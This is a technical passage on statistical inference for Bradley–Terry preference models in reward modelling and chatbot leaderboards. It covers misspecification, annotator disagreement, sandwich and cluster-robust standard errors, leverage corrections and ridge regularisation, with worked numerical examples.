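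The link function is wrong when preferences depend on the reward difference, but not through the logistic curve. Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's normal curve makes little difference, because after rescaling the two never differ by more than about one percentage point. A ceiling on the win probability matters much more. If annotators click the wrong button 10% of the time, no response can win more than 90% of its comparisons. A true reward difference of 5 then produces log-odds of only 2.1, while a difference of 1 still produces 0.78. Ye and colleagues point to signs of this in HH, a public Anthropic dataset with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two earlier studies got their best results on it by assuming that 10% of the labels were flipped. Those results suggest that some labels are wrong, but they don't establish the error rate, because the 10% setting was the one that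 trained the best policy.

Leaving a feature out of the reward model shifts the weights on the features that remain. Suppose annotators give a weight of 0.5 to citing a source and 1 to being longer, but the reward model includes only the source feature. If the response with the source is the longer one in 80% of comparisons and the shorter one in the rest, the fitted weight on having a source converges to 0.99, because it absorbs most of the effect of length. If length is unrelated to sources, the weight converges to 0.40, which is below 0.5 because the unexplained variation in length pulls the average win probability towards one half. So a missing feature biases a logistic regression even when it is uncorrelated with every feature in the model.

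The Bradley–Terry likelihood has no term for ties, so the analyst has to choose how to handle them. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 40 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 see no difference. Dropping the ties gives A a win probability of 67% and a reward difference of 0.69 over B. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 60% and 0.41. Both choices are defensible, but they define different targets, so a paper that reports an interval for the reward difference should state which one it used.

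### Annotators who differ

Two equally large groups of annotators each follow a Bradley–Terry model, with reward differences between A and B of +3 and −1. The first group prefers A 95.3% of the time and the second 26.9%. In their pooled labels, A wins 61.1% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.45, whereas the average reward difference is 1. The logistic curve flattens at the top, so strong preferences count for less in the pooled labels than in the average. With other group sizes, the pooled log-odds and the average can have opposite signs. If the first group makes up 30% of annotators, the average difference is 0.2 in favour of A, but the pooled log-odds are −0.10.

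On a single pair, some reward difference always fits the pooled probability. With a third response, the pooled preferences can fail to fit a Bradley–Terry model even though each group follows one exactly. Suppose the two groups' reward differences between B and C are +3 and −1, the same as between A and B. Their differences between A and C are then +6 and −2. The pooled log-odds are 0.45 for A over B, 0.45 for B over C and 0.23 for A over C, but a Bradley–Terry model requires the last to be the sum of the first two, 0.90.

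Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they received. They prove that if every response can have its own score and all pairs are equally common, the fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This holds because the likelihood equations make each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so a response that wins more must have a higher score.

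A ranking by average win rate can differ from a ranking by average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families, and these users slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The few who need the grants benefit greatly from reading about them. Average utility therefore favours mentioning the grants, but the fitted reward favours leaving them out because most users prefer that. The two rankings agree if annotators' deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for each response. This condition is unlikely to hold for responses that sharply divide people.

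No algorithm can fix this using comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method ranks average utilities wrongly for some populations, even with unlimited data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the error in the average reward can be arbitrarily large even with only two annotators and two responses. The 61.1% from above illustrates why, since it could come from two groups with reward differences of 0.45 and 0.45, +3 and −1, or +10 and −1.26. The averages are 0.45, 1 and 4.4, but the pooled labels look the same in all three cases.

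Ranking by average win rate also makes the target sensitive to near-duplicate responses. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, at 65% against 55% for B. Adding two close paraphrases of C makes the win rates against C count three times, which raises B's average to 67.5% and lowers A's to 62.5%. B then has a higher fitted reward than A, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

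Procaccia and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in a small experiment. They had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave its highest average reward to descriptions about romance. After they added near-duplicates, descriptions about art got the highest average reward. The experiment shows that the problem can occur with text, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice, because the annotators were simulated and their preferences invented.

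### Checking for misspecification

The simplest check is a calibration test, which groups held-out comparisons by fitted reward difference and compares the predicted and observed win rates in each group. In the one-feature example with 90% of comparisons at z = 1, the model predicts 89% agreement at z = 3, but annotators agree only 80% of the time. With 400 held-out comparisons at z = 3, the observed rate has a standard error of 2 points, so the 9-point gap would be clear.

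A calibration check can miss a wrong preference model. In the three-way cycle, the model predicts 50% for every pair, and it passes if the order of the two responses is random, because the first response then wins half the time. The model that includes sources but not length also passes if sources and length are related in the same way in the held-out comparisons as in the training data. It fails only when that relation changes, for instance because a policy has learned to add sources to short answers.

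Detecting a cycle requires repeated votes on the same three responses. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the 60% cycle they add up to 1.22. With 100 votes per pair, the standard error of the sum is 0.35 and the violation is clear. With 10 votes per pair, the standard error is 1.12 and the violation cannot be distinguished from noise. The sum is also nonzero (0.67) in the two-group example, which has no cycle, so it can detect violations of the model other than intransitivity. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test for whole datasets, and *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) extends the idea to other link functions. The size of violation that the second test can detect depends on which items are compared with each other, and its theory does not cover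 dependent comparisons. Leaderboards have enough repeated votes for such tests, but reward-model datasets usually do not, because most of their responses appear only once.

White's information-matrix test exploits the fact that under a correct model the variance of the score contributions equals the curvature of the loss. In the one-feature example with 90% of comparisons at z = 1, the variance is 0.342 and the curvature 0.286, a gap of 20%. Because the labels are 0 or 1, one comparison's contribution to the gap simplifies to

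(c − p̂)(1 − 2p̂)zzᵀ.

The test is therefore in effect a calibration check, and it gives no weight to comparisons with a predicted probability of one half. It also fails to detect the cycle. The test is hard to use on large models because the matrix has so many entries. With 4,096 features, about 8.4 million are distinct, so an analyst has to choose a few to test.

Pukdee and colleagues propose a diagnostic that needs no repeated votes. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent, and they suggest testing for this. They treat strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when annotators produce the chosen response by editing the rejected one. However, independence is sufficient but not necessary, and ordinary preference data violate it even when the model holds exactly. For example, a policy might give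 responses with reward 0 half of the time and reward 3 otherwise. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the rejected response has reward 0 in 91% of comparisons where the chosen response has reward 0, but in only 66% of those where the chosen response has reward 3. With enough data, a test would reject independence here even though the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of utilities to each response instead of a single score. They then compute r², the share of the total variance in utility that comes from differences between the responses' means. They tested this on HH, where half of the labels reflect helpfulness and half harmlessness. With a normal distribution for each response, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together, so it detected the conflict between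 the two objectives even though the model was not given the objective behind each label. However, r² has no absolute scale. A second version of the method, with a more flexible distribution, gave 0.41 on both together and 0.53 on the harmlessness labels alone, the same value that the first version gave on both together.

### Remedies and what they still assume

Adding features or using a larger network helps if the reward model was too simple. These changes cannot remove cycles in the preferences or reconcile annotators who disagree, and the more flexible model needs more data for the same precision. A general preference model has no reward and instead predicts the winner from both responses together. It can represent cycles, but then there may be no best response to train a policy toward.

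A model can also allow for differences between annotators. Liu, Lu and Sun's reliability model does this but keeps one reward function for everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead fit a distribution of utilities for each response, which allows for real disagreement and needs no information about who labelled what. The spread of the distribution represents this disagreement, not estimation uncertainty. They scored each response by a low quantile of its distribution, so that a response has to be acceptable under most readings of the labels. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this reduced the share of cases in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher from 32% to 13%, at the same accuracy on helpfulness. The method assumes that the utilities of the two responses vary independently, which is doubtful when one person judges both.

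To limit the influence of near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. A paraphrase then splits the original's weight instead of adding to it. In the Paris experiment, the average rewards of the three topics barely changed when they added the duplicates. The guarantee assumes that annotators' rewards change smoothly with the numerical representation of the text, and the analyst has to define "all possible responses". The Bradley–Terry model can still be wrong with these weights, although the target of the fit is less arbitrary.

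Ye and colleagues keep the same target and try to estimate it more precisely. They first fit an auxiliary preference model, which can be as flexible as they like. To fit the ordinary reward model, they then take the usual loss on the labelled pairs, subtract the expected loss on those pairs under the auxiliary model, and add the expected loss, under the same model, on fresh pairs drawn from the policy that generated the original responses. If they know that policy, the two corrections cancel on average, so the target stays the same. The corrections remove the variation due to which pairs were sampled.

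An auxiliary model cannot reduce the variance of the weight when the preference model is correct, because the score contributions then average to zero for every pair, whereas under a wrong preference model they average to zero only over the whole mix of pairs. In the one-feature example with 90% of comparisons at z = 1, the mean score contribution is 0.03 at z = 1 and −0.28 at z = 3, so a sample with slightly too many pairs at z = 3 gives a weight that is too low. Even a perfect auxiliary model would reduce the variance of the weight by only 2.5% in this example, because the rest comes from randomness in the labels.

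Ye and colleagues report much larger benefits in their experiments. On HH, a GPT judge preferred their policy's responses to a DPO policy's about 80% of the time, and to the strongest competitor's 53% to 64% of the time. These win rates show that the policy improved by the judge's standards, but measuring how much of the improvement came from lower variance would require refitting both methods on many samples and comparing the spread.

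Their estimator is also doubly robust, which means that it converges to the right value if either the auxiliary model or the assumed response policy is correct. This guarantee requires both the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model to be correct, so it does not apply when the preference model is wrong. For a misspecified model, Ye and colleagues split the policy's expected shortfall from the best achievable reward into a part due to the variance of the estimate and a part due to the pseudo-true parameter. Their method reduces the first part but does not change the second.

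### Whether the pseudo-true parameter deserves an interval

A confidence interval can have correct coverage for θ† even if the model is wrong. *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian "sandwich" estimator* (2010) presents this as a strength, since analysts can make valid large-sample inferences about a linear trend when the real relationship is curved. Defenders can add that every model is an approximation, and that the best approximation is a well-defined property of the population.

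The statistician David Freedman objected in 2006 that a correct standard error does little good if the quantity being estimated has no useful meaning. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) develops the theory of such standard errors but accepts that they do not solve this "first-order problem". *Linear Model and Extensions* says that they are unlikely to help when the model for the mean is badly wrong.

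For preference data, whether an interval for θ† is useful depends on what the developers do with the fit. On a leaderboard where every pair of models meets equally often, the scores rank the models by average win rate. Average win rate is meaningful whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, and readers can use an interval around it to judge whether another round of votes would be likely to change the order. An interval for θ† can also help a team judge whether two batches of comparisons, collected in the same way, really differ.

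Policy training is a harder case because it produces responses that are rare in the reward model's training comparisons. When 90% of 10,000 comparisons are at z = 1, the one-feature model's 95% interval for the win probability at z = 3 is 88% to 90%, but the true probability is 80%. Another million comparisons with the same mix would only narrow the interval around 89%.

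## The sandwich variance estimator

The variance simplifies to the Fisher form I⁻¹/n when the preference model is correct, because the variance of the score contributions then equals the curvature. When the model is wrong, the two generally differ and don't cancel, so the variance of the score contributions remains between two copies of the inverse curvature, hence the name "sandwich".

### From the estimating equation to A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n

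Let qᵢ = σ(θ†ᵀzᵢ) be the model's probability for comparison i at the pseudo-true parameter θ†, and let sᵢ = (cᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ be the score contribution there. The estimating equation sets the score contributions at θ̂ to zero on average. Expanding it to first order around θ† gives

0 ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ − A(θ̂ − θ†), where A = E[q(1 − q)zzᵀ],

and therefore

θ̂ − θ† ≈ A⁻¹ × (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ.

The score contributions have mean zero over the population of comparisons, because that condition defines θ†. If the comparisons are independent, the average of the sᵢ has variance B/n, where B = E[(c − q)²zzᵀ]. The central limit theorem then gives

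√n(θ̂ − θ†) → N(0, A⁻¹BA⁻¹).

The argument requires independence and a fixed population that supplies both the pairs and the labels, but the true probabilities need not follow a logistic curve. When the model is wrong, the fit shifts with the mix of pairs in the sample, and the matrix B includes this variation. Andreas Buja and his co-authors describe the same effect in linear regression, where random features add sampling variability of order 1/√n.

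*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) applies the formula to a judge's comparisons of a fixed set of items. It describes the results as intervals for the projection of those comparisons onto the model.

### The computation for a linear reward model

1. Fit θ̂ by logistic regression of c on z without an intercept.
2. Compute the fitted probabilities p̂ᵢ = σ(θ̂ᵀzᵢ) and the residuals êᵢ = cᵢ − p̂ᵢ.
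3. Multiply each residual by its feature difference to get the score contribution ŝᵢ = êᵢzᵢ. These must sum to zero; if they do not, the fit has not converged.
4. Compute Â = (1/n) Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ.
5. Compute B̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ŝᵢŝᵢᵀ.
6. Compute V = Â⁻¹B̂Â⁻¹/n.
7. For two responses with feature difference z, report zᵀθ̂ ± 1.96√(zᵀVz).

Only steps 3 and 5 go beyond the Fisher calculation. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both the residual and z, so it leaves the score contribution unchanged.

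The two-value example, with 90% of comparisons at z = 1, shows the steps at work. Suppose 1,000 comparisons come out exactly as expected. The fitted weight is 0.705, and there are only four kinds of comparison:

| z | Label | Number | Residual | Score contribution | Sum of squared contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 630 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 68.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 270 | −0.669 | −0.669 | 120.9 |
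| 3 | 1 | 80 | 0.108 | 0.323 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | −0.892 | −2.677 | 143.3 |

The last column adds up to nB̂ = 341.5, and nÂ is 285.7. The sandwich variance is 341.5/285.7² = 0.00418, so the standard error is 0.065. The Fisher formula gives 1/√285.7, or 0.059. At z = 3, both formulas give an interval of about 85% to 92% for the win probability, which excludes the true value of 80%.

### What is peculiar to binary labels

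In linear regression, the sandwich estimator often matters even when the fitted line is right, because the noise may be larger for some observations than for others. This reason doesn't apply to binary labels, because a binary label's mean determines its variance.

Let p be the true probability and q the model's. Because c² = c, one comparison adds (c − q)(1 − 2q)zzᵀ to B − A, the quantity behind White's information-matrix test. Averaging over labels and pairs gives

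B − A = E[(p − q)(1 − 2q)zzᵀ].

For independent comparisons, then, the sandwich departs from the Fisher variance only if the fitted probabilities are wrong. Differences between annotators do not change this. If each annotator labels one comparison and the model gets the pooled probabilities right, B equals A however much the annotators disagree. (If one annotator labels many comparisons, the covariances between them enter B, and the calculation above has to sum the score contributions within each annotator first.)

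B is larger than A when the model is overconfident, with q further from one half than p, and smaller when the model is underconfident. Suppose the true win probabilities in the two-value example were 0.60 at z = 1 and 0.95 at z = 3. The fitted weight would be 0.56, and the model would predict only 0.84 at z = 3. With 1,000 comparisons, the sandwich standard error would be 0.050 and the Fisher standard error 0.055. A sandwich error below the Fisher error therefore doesn't indicate a programming mistake.

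The fitted probabilities also limit how far the sandwich and Fisher variances can differ. For a comparison with fitted probability q above one half, the ratio of the expected squared residual to q(1 − q) lies between (1 − q)/q and q/(1 − q), whatever the true probability is. If every fitted probability lies between 30% and 70%, the sandwich variance of any reward difference is between 0.43 and 2.33 times the Fisher variance. At q = 0.5 the ratio is exactly 1, so the sandwich estimator, like the information-matrix test, does not detect the three-way cycle.

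### Freedman's objection and the replies

In *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012), included in his collected papers, David Freedman objects that a correct standard error does little good if the quantity being estimated is meaningless. He adds that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, and the sandwich is unlikely to help much.

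The identity for B − A makes that addition precise for preference labels, since the correction is proportional to the errors in the fitted probabilities. The two-value example illustrates the objection. Replacing the Fisher formula with the sandwich adds less than 0.006 to the standard error, while changing the share of comparisons at z = 1 from 90% to 10% moves the pseudo-true weight from 0.70 to 0.47, about forty times as much.

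The sandwich variance does not always reveal bias in the fitted weights. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to simulated comparisons with normal noise, or with logistic noise on a non-standard scale, and found a bias above 0.16 in one parameter. Logistic noise on another scale still satisfies the Bradley–Terry model, with every weight multiplied by the same constant, so the fitted probabilities are right and B equals A. In that case, the difference between the fitted and original weights counts as bias only if someone needs the weights in their original units.

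Buja and his co-authors defend the projection by treating a fitted slope as a summary of the joint distribution of features and outcomes, which exists whether or not the model holds. But this definition of the parameter depends on the distribution of the features, so anyone who reports the slope has to state that distribution.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. The paper defines the scores as the values that minimise the expected loss when every pair of models is equally likely. The site does not sample pairs equally, so the paper weights each vote by 1/P, where P is the probability of choosing that pair. With these weights, the values being estimated no longer depend on how the site samples pairs, and the scores rank models by average win rate.

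That target is one choice among several. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the target as the set of scores whose differences are closest, in squared distance, to the true log-odds of all pairs, weighted equally. With one log-odds value per pair, a model's score is proportional to the sum of its log-odds against the others. Suppose model A beats B 60% of the time and C 80% of the time, and B beats C 97% of the time. A has the higher average win rate (70% against 68.5%), but B has the higher sum of log-odds (3.1 against 1.8). Valid intervals for the two targets could therefore support different winners.

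For a reward model the defence is weaker, because the policy decides which feature differences will matter, and it does so after the fit. Developers could weight the comparisons to match the mix they expect. The sandwich then uses

A = E[w q(1 − q)zzᵀ] and B = E[w²(c − q)²zzᵀ],

where w is the weight and q comes from the weighted fit. Suppose they have 1,000 comparisons, 90% of them at z = 1, and want the weight for an even mix. The target becomes 0.52. The standard error is 0.079, twice the 0.038 that an evenly mixed sample of the same size would give, because the 100 comparisons at z = 3 now carry half the total weight. The inverse of the weighted curvature, A⁻¹/n, would give 0.036, and a nominal 95% interval based on it would have coverage of about 63%. Weighting breaks the equality of A and B even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so a weighted fit always needs the sandwich.

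Weights cannot help with feature differences that never occur in the training data. Andrew Gelman's advice fits this case better. In *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), he writes that he has no plans to use robust standard errors because he would model the clustering and unequal variances directly. With binary labels, the unequal variances follow from the probabilities, so his advice amounts to improving the preference model and its features. This is more useful for a reward model because an accurate interval for the wrong reward difference does not protect the policy.

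### The Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, is the most prominent user of these intervals for preference data. Chiang and colleagues considered bootstrap and sandwich intervals and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. They cite Freedman's paper for its technical assumptions, not for its objection. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives a different history. According to its entry for 23 July 2025, the site had previously used the bootstrap and had recently switched to a closed-form equation based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, which minimise an average loss. That theorem is the one derived above, although the entry does not use the word "sandwich".

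The same entry introduced an improved scheme that gives less weight to battles the more often they appear. The intervals became wider and more models tied, as the weighted formula implies. The scheme gives up precision to keep the estimation target fixed, which matters only if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

LMArena goes further in its September 2025 policy, which states that the scores remain unbiased however the site sets the sampling probabilities. That can be true for the choice of model pairs, but weighting the pairs does not correct for the mix of prompts. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from direct chats that it had converted into battles, and warned that scores might shift slightly. Prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more often concern coding. The new votes also favoured the model on the left, and models from the same organisation as the model that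 wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena applied Gelman's remedy on a small scale by adding a feature to the fit for each of these biases.

LMArena has published its ranking code as an open-source package, *Arena-Rank*, which computes the intervals in closed form. The package's sample output lists a rating, a variance and an interval for each model, and each interval is the rating plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. In that output, the March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,097.9 with a variance of 65.7, and OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1,079.4 with a variance of 11.1.

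In its account of rank ranges, Arena explains that the leaderboard treats a model as possibly ranked above another unless the other's interval lies entirely higher. The intervals of these two models overlap, from 1,082.0 to 1,113.8 and from 1,072.9 to 1,085.9, so o3 might rank above the Gemini preview. But if their errors are nearly uncorrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.3 to 35.7, which excludes zero. Requiring intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing one difference, but it doesn't guarantee that all ranks are right at once. Chiang and colleagues obtained such a guarantee from a joint confidence region for all the scores, which for 50 models uses a multiplier of 8.1 instead of 1.96.

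### Small samples and leverage

The fit chooses θ̂ to match the labels at hand, so the residuals are on average smaller than the errors cᵢ − qᵢ they stand in for. This biases B̂ downwards. How much depends on each comparison's leverage, its pull on its own fitted value:

hᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) zᵢᵀ [Σⱼ p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ)zⱼzⱼᵀ]⁻¹ zᵢ.

The leverages hᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d, the number of features. If the model is correct, the expected squared residual is approximately pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − hᵢ).

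Several corrections are known as HC1 to HC3, where HC stands for heteroskedasticity-consistent and HC0 is the uncorrected sandwich. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the linear-regression versions as special cases of formulas for clustered data. The logistic versions below use the leverage just defined. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and ten features, one of which marks responses that contain a table. Only five comparisons are between a response with a table and one without. In each of these, the two responses match on the other nine features, and annotators chose the response with the table in three of the five. Each of the five comparisons has a leverage of 0.2.

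| Version | What replaces êᵢ² in B̂ | Standard error of the weight on tables |
|---|---|---|
| HC0 | êᵢ² | 0.91 |
| HC1 | êᵢ² × n/(n − d) | 0.92 |
| HC2 | êᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ) | 1.02 |
| HC3 | êᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)² | 1.14 |

HC1 spreads the correction evenly over the data and so barely touches a feature that depends on five comparisons. HC2 removes the bias in each squared residual. HC3 approximates the jackknife, which refits the model without each comparison in turn and adds up the squared changes in the weights. Leaving out comparison i changes θ̂ by roughly

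−[Σⱼ p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ)zⱼzⱼᵀ]⁻¹ zᵢêᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

This formula is exact in linear regression. In logistic regression it is a single step towards the new fit.

For clustered linear regression, MacKinnon and colleagues report simulations in which the jackknife version usually gives the most reliable tests, though they can reject too rarely. This does not necessarily hold for logistic regression, where overfitting also pushes the fitted probabilities towards 0 and 1. That lowers Â and raises its inverse, which cancels part of the downward bias. In the cited-sources example it cancels all of the bias, and HC0 equals the Fisher variance. The weight on tables has a problem that no correction can fix. With a true win probability of 0.6, all five labels agree 9% of the time, and the fit then has no finite estimate.

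Large feature sets raise the leverage of every comparison. With 4,096 features and 62,000 comparisons, the average leverage is 0.07. HC1 increases the standard errors by 3.5%, and HC3 by about 7% if leverages are similar. With 10,000 comparisons, the average leverage is 0.41, and the increases are 30% for HC1 and 69% for HC3. A gap that large between the two corrections suggests that the first-order expansion has become unreliable.

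The sandwich estimator is also noisy. In the table of four kinds of comparison, 20 surprising labels out of 1,000 account for 42% of B̂. A sample of 100, with ten comparisons at z = 3, would contain two such labels on average, but 11% of the time it would contain none. In that case, if the other 90 labels split as expected, the sandwich standard error would be 0.19 and the Fisher one 0.21, whereas their long-run values are 0.20 and 0.19. To allow for this noise, analysts can replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from a t distribution. The economists Imbens and Kolesar recommend routinely using one such method, the Bell–McCaffrey adjustment.

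### Ridge regularisation

Developers often penalise large weights, and not only to keep the estimate finite. Arena does so in an extended version of its model to prevent overfitting and make the solution unique. Ridge regularisation adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss, and the estimating equation becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − σ(θᵀzᵢ))zᵢ − λθ = 0.

With unlimited data the solution converges to θ_λ, the value at which E[(p − σ(θ_λᵀz))z] = λθ_λ. This lies closer to zero than θ†. The curvature becomes

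A_λ = E[q(1 − q)zzᵀ] + λI,

where q now denotes the probability at θ_λ and I the identity matrix. The penalty is not random, so it adds nothing to B directly. But the score contributions now have mean λθ_λ instead of zero, and B has to be their variance around that mean:

B_λ = E[(c − q)²zzᵀ] − λ²θ_λθ_λᵀ.

The sandwich A_λ⁻¹B_λA_λ⁻¹/n then gives a valid large-sample variance around θ_λ.

In the cited-sources example, with 70 choices of the source out of 100 and λ = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.85 to 0.58 and its standard error from 0.22 to 0.14, giving an interval from 0.31 to 0.86. If the true win probability is 0.7, such intervals contain the true weight of 0.85 in only 55% of samples. Their width is right for the value that the regularised estimate converges to, but they are centred too low for the true weight. With λ = 0.01 the weight falls by only 0.04, which is small beside a standard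 error of 0.21. In general the shift becomes negligible if λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, but choosing λ for predictive accuracy does not guarantee this.

The more serious danger arises in directions that the comparisons barely cover. Suppose the comparisons supply total information of 0.1 about some direction and the total penalty nλ is 10. Without the penalty, the standard error in that direction would be 1/√0.1, or about 3.2. With it, the sandwich gives √0.1/10.1, or about 0.03, because the penalty holds the estimated weight near zero almost regardless of the data.

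The inverse of the penalised curvature, A_λ⁻¹/n, gives a standard error of 0.31 in the same direction. In Bayesian terms, it is the approximate posterior covariance of the weights under a normal prior centred at zero with variance 1/(nλ). As coverage falls, this estimate of uncertainty rises to a limit set by the prior, while the sandwich estimate goes to zero. The sandwich from a heavily penalised fit is therefore unsuitable for flagging unfamiliar responses.

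## Comparisons that share annotators, prompts or responses

The sandwich estimator gives valid standard errors even when the preference model is wrong, but only if the comparisons are independent. In preference data they rarely are, because labels cost less when each annotator labels many comparisons and each prompt is used in several. Treating such comparisons as independent does not change the fitted weights, but it usually makes their standard errors too small.

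### Where the dependence comes from

If an annotator dislikes long answers, all her score contributions tend to push the weight on length down, while a colleague's do not. (Annotators with different rewards can also change the value the fit converges to, which is a separate problem from precision.) Similarly, if a prompt asks for a one-line answer, length counts against a response in every comparison on that prompt. And if a response contains a factual error that the reward model's features miss, it will lose to every response it is compared with more often than the model predicts.

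Developers add further dependence between comparisons when they expand rankings or ratings into pairs. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers used every pair. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, but the annotator produced only one ordering. The developers found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, so they kept all the pairs from a ranking together in training, which helped the optimisation but added no information.

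In PRISM, annotators gave scores to several responses. Liu, Lu and Sun paired the responses to each prompt and counted the higher-scored one as preferred. This produced about 28 comparisons per annotator, which their likelihood treats as independent draws. These comparisons also cannot show a cycle in one person's preferences, because a single list of scores always gives a consistent order.

### The design effect

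Suppose 50 annotators each compare two chatbots, A and B, on 20 prompts, and A wins 600 of the 1,000 votes. The log-odds of a vote for A are 0.405, and the formula for independent votes gives a standard error of 1/√(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.065. If any two votes by the same annotator have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the annotators' rates of choosing A vary around 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

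If one vote has variance v, the sum of M votes by one annotator has variance

Mv + M(M − 1)ρv = Mv × [1 + (M − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which MacKinnon and colleagues call the Moulton factor. Here it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.9 = 1.70, from 0.065 to 0.110, and the 1,000 votes give the same precision as about 345 independent votes. The nominal 95% interval from the independence formula extends only 1.96/1.70 = 1.15 true standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it covers the true value about 75% of the time.

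The design effect grows with the number of votes per annotator, so even a tiny correlation can matter. With 1,000 votes per annotator and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 11. Extra votes from the same people soon do little to reduce the standard error. With 50 annotators and a correlation of 0.1, it cannot fall below 0.091 however many votes each casts, whereas 500 annotators with two votes each would bring it down to 0.068.

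In a reward model, the design effect depends on the correlation between score contributions, so each weight has its own design effect. If annotators differ in their taste for length but agree about sources, the standard error of the weight on length rises much more than that of the weight on sources. An annotator who tends to choose whichever response appears first produces correlated labels, but if the order is random, this habit pushes the score contributions in random directions and does little harm.

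Treating an annotator's comparisons as independent especially understates the uncertainty in coefficients on annotator traits, because a trait has the same value in all of a person's comparisons. With 28 comparisons per annotator and a correlation of 0.1 among them, Liu, Lu and Sun's interval for the difference in reliability between men and women should be nearly twice as wide.

### What a ranking is worth

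How much information a ranking loses to dependence can be calculated exactly when K responses have equal rewards and the annotator orders them at random. Take response A, which has K − 1 comparisons, each with a win probability of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. A beats both B and C if it is the best of the three, which has probability 1/3. For independent labels the probability would be 1/4. The covariance between two of A's labels is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and their correlation is 1/3. The design effect for A's number of wins is

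1 + (K − 2)/3 = (K + 1)/3.

The same factor applies to every weight in the reward model. Let W_j be the number of wins of response j and φ_j its features. At equal rewards, the score contributions of all the pairs in one ranking add up to

Σ_j (W_j − (K − 1)/2) φ_j,

so the labels enter only through the numbers of wins. These always total K(K − 1)/2, whether the labels are independent or come from a ranking. By symmetry, the covariance between two responses' wins is then −1/(K − 1) times the variance of one response's wins in both cases. A ranking thus multiplies every variance and covariance by (K + 1)/3, and B equals (K + 1)/3 times A.

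| Responses ranked | Pairs | Factor by which independence understates the variance | Equivalent independent comparisons | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 3.6 | 87% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.33 | 6.4 | 80% |
| 9 | 36 | 3.33 | 10.8 | 72% |

Expanding the ranking into pairs is still worthwhile, because it is worth almost eleven independent comparisons, while nine responses in separate pairs would give only four. The mistake is to count it as 36. When the rewards are unequal, the factor differs between weights. It also leaves out any dependence caused by the annotator's tastes, which can affect all 36 comparisons.

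Another option is to fit the ranking directly with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. The model's Fisher information accounts for the dependence within a ranking. With equal rewards, a ranking of nine carries as much information as about 12.3 independent comparisons, compared with 10.8 for the pairwise fit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that under this model both the pairwise and full-ranking fits converge to the true weights, and that the full-ranking fit is more efficient in large samples.

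### Summing score contributions within clusters

A cluster-robust variance needs no value for ρ. For each cluster g, add up the score contributions of its comparisons:

S_g = Σ ŝᵢ over the comparisons i in cluster g.

Then replace B̂ in the sandwich with

B̂_cl = (1/n) Σ_g S_g S_gᵀ,

and compute V = Â⁻¹B̂_clÂ⁻¹/n as before. Multiplying out S_g S_gᵀ gives the product of every two score contributions in the cluster, whereas the ordinary sandwich keeps only the product of each with itself. The additional products estimate the covariances. Comparisons within a cluster may depend on each other in any way, provided that score contributions in different clusters are uncorrelated.

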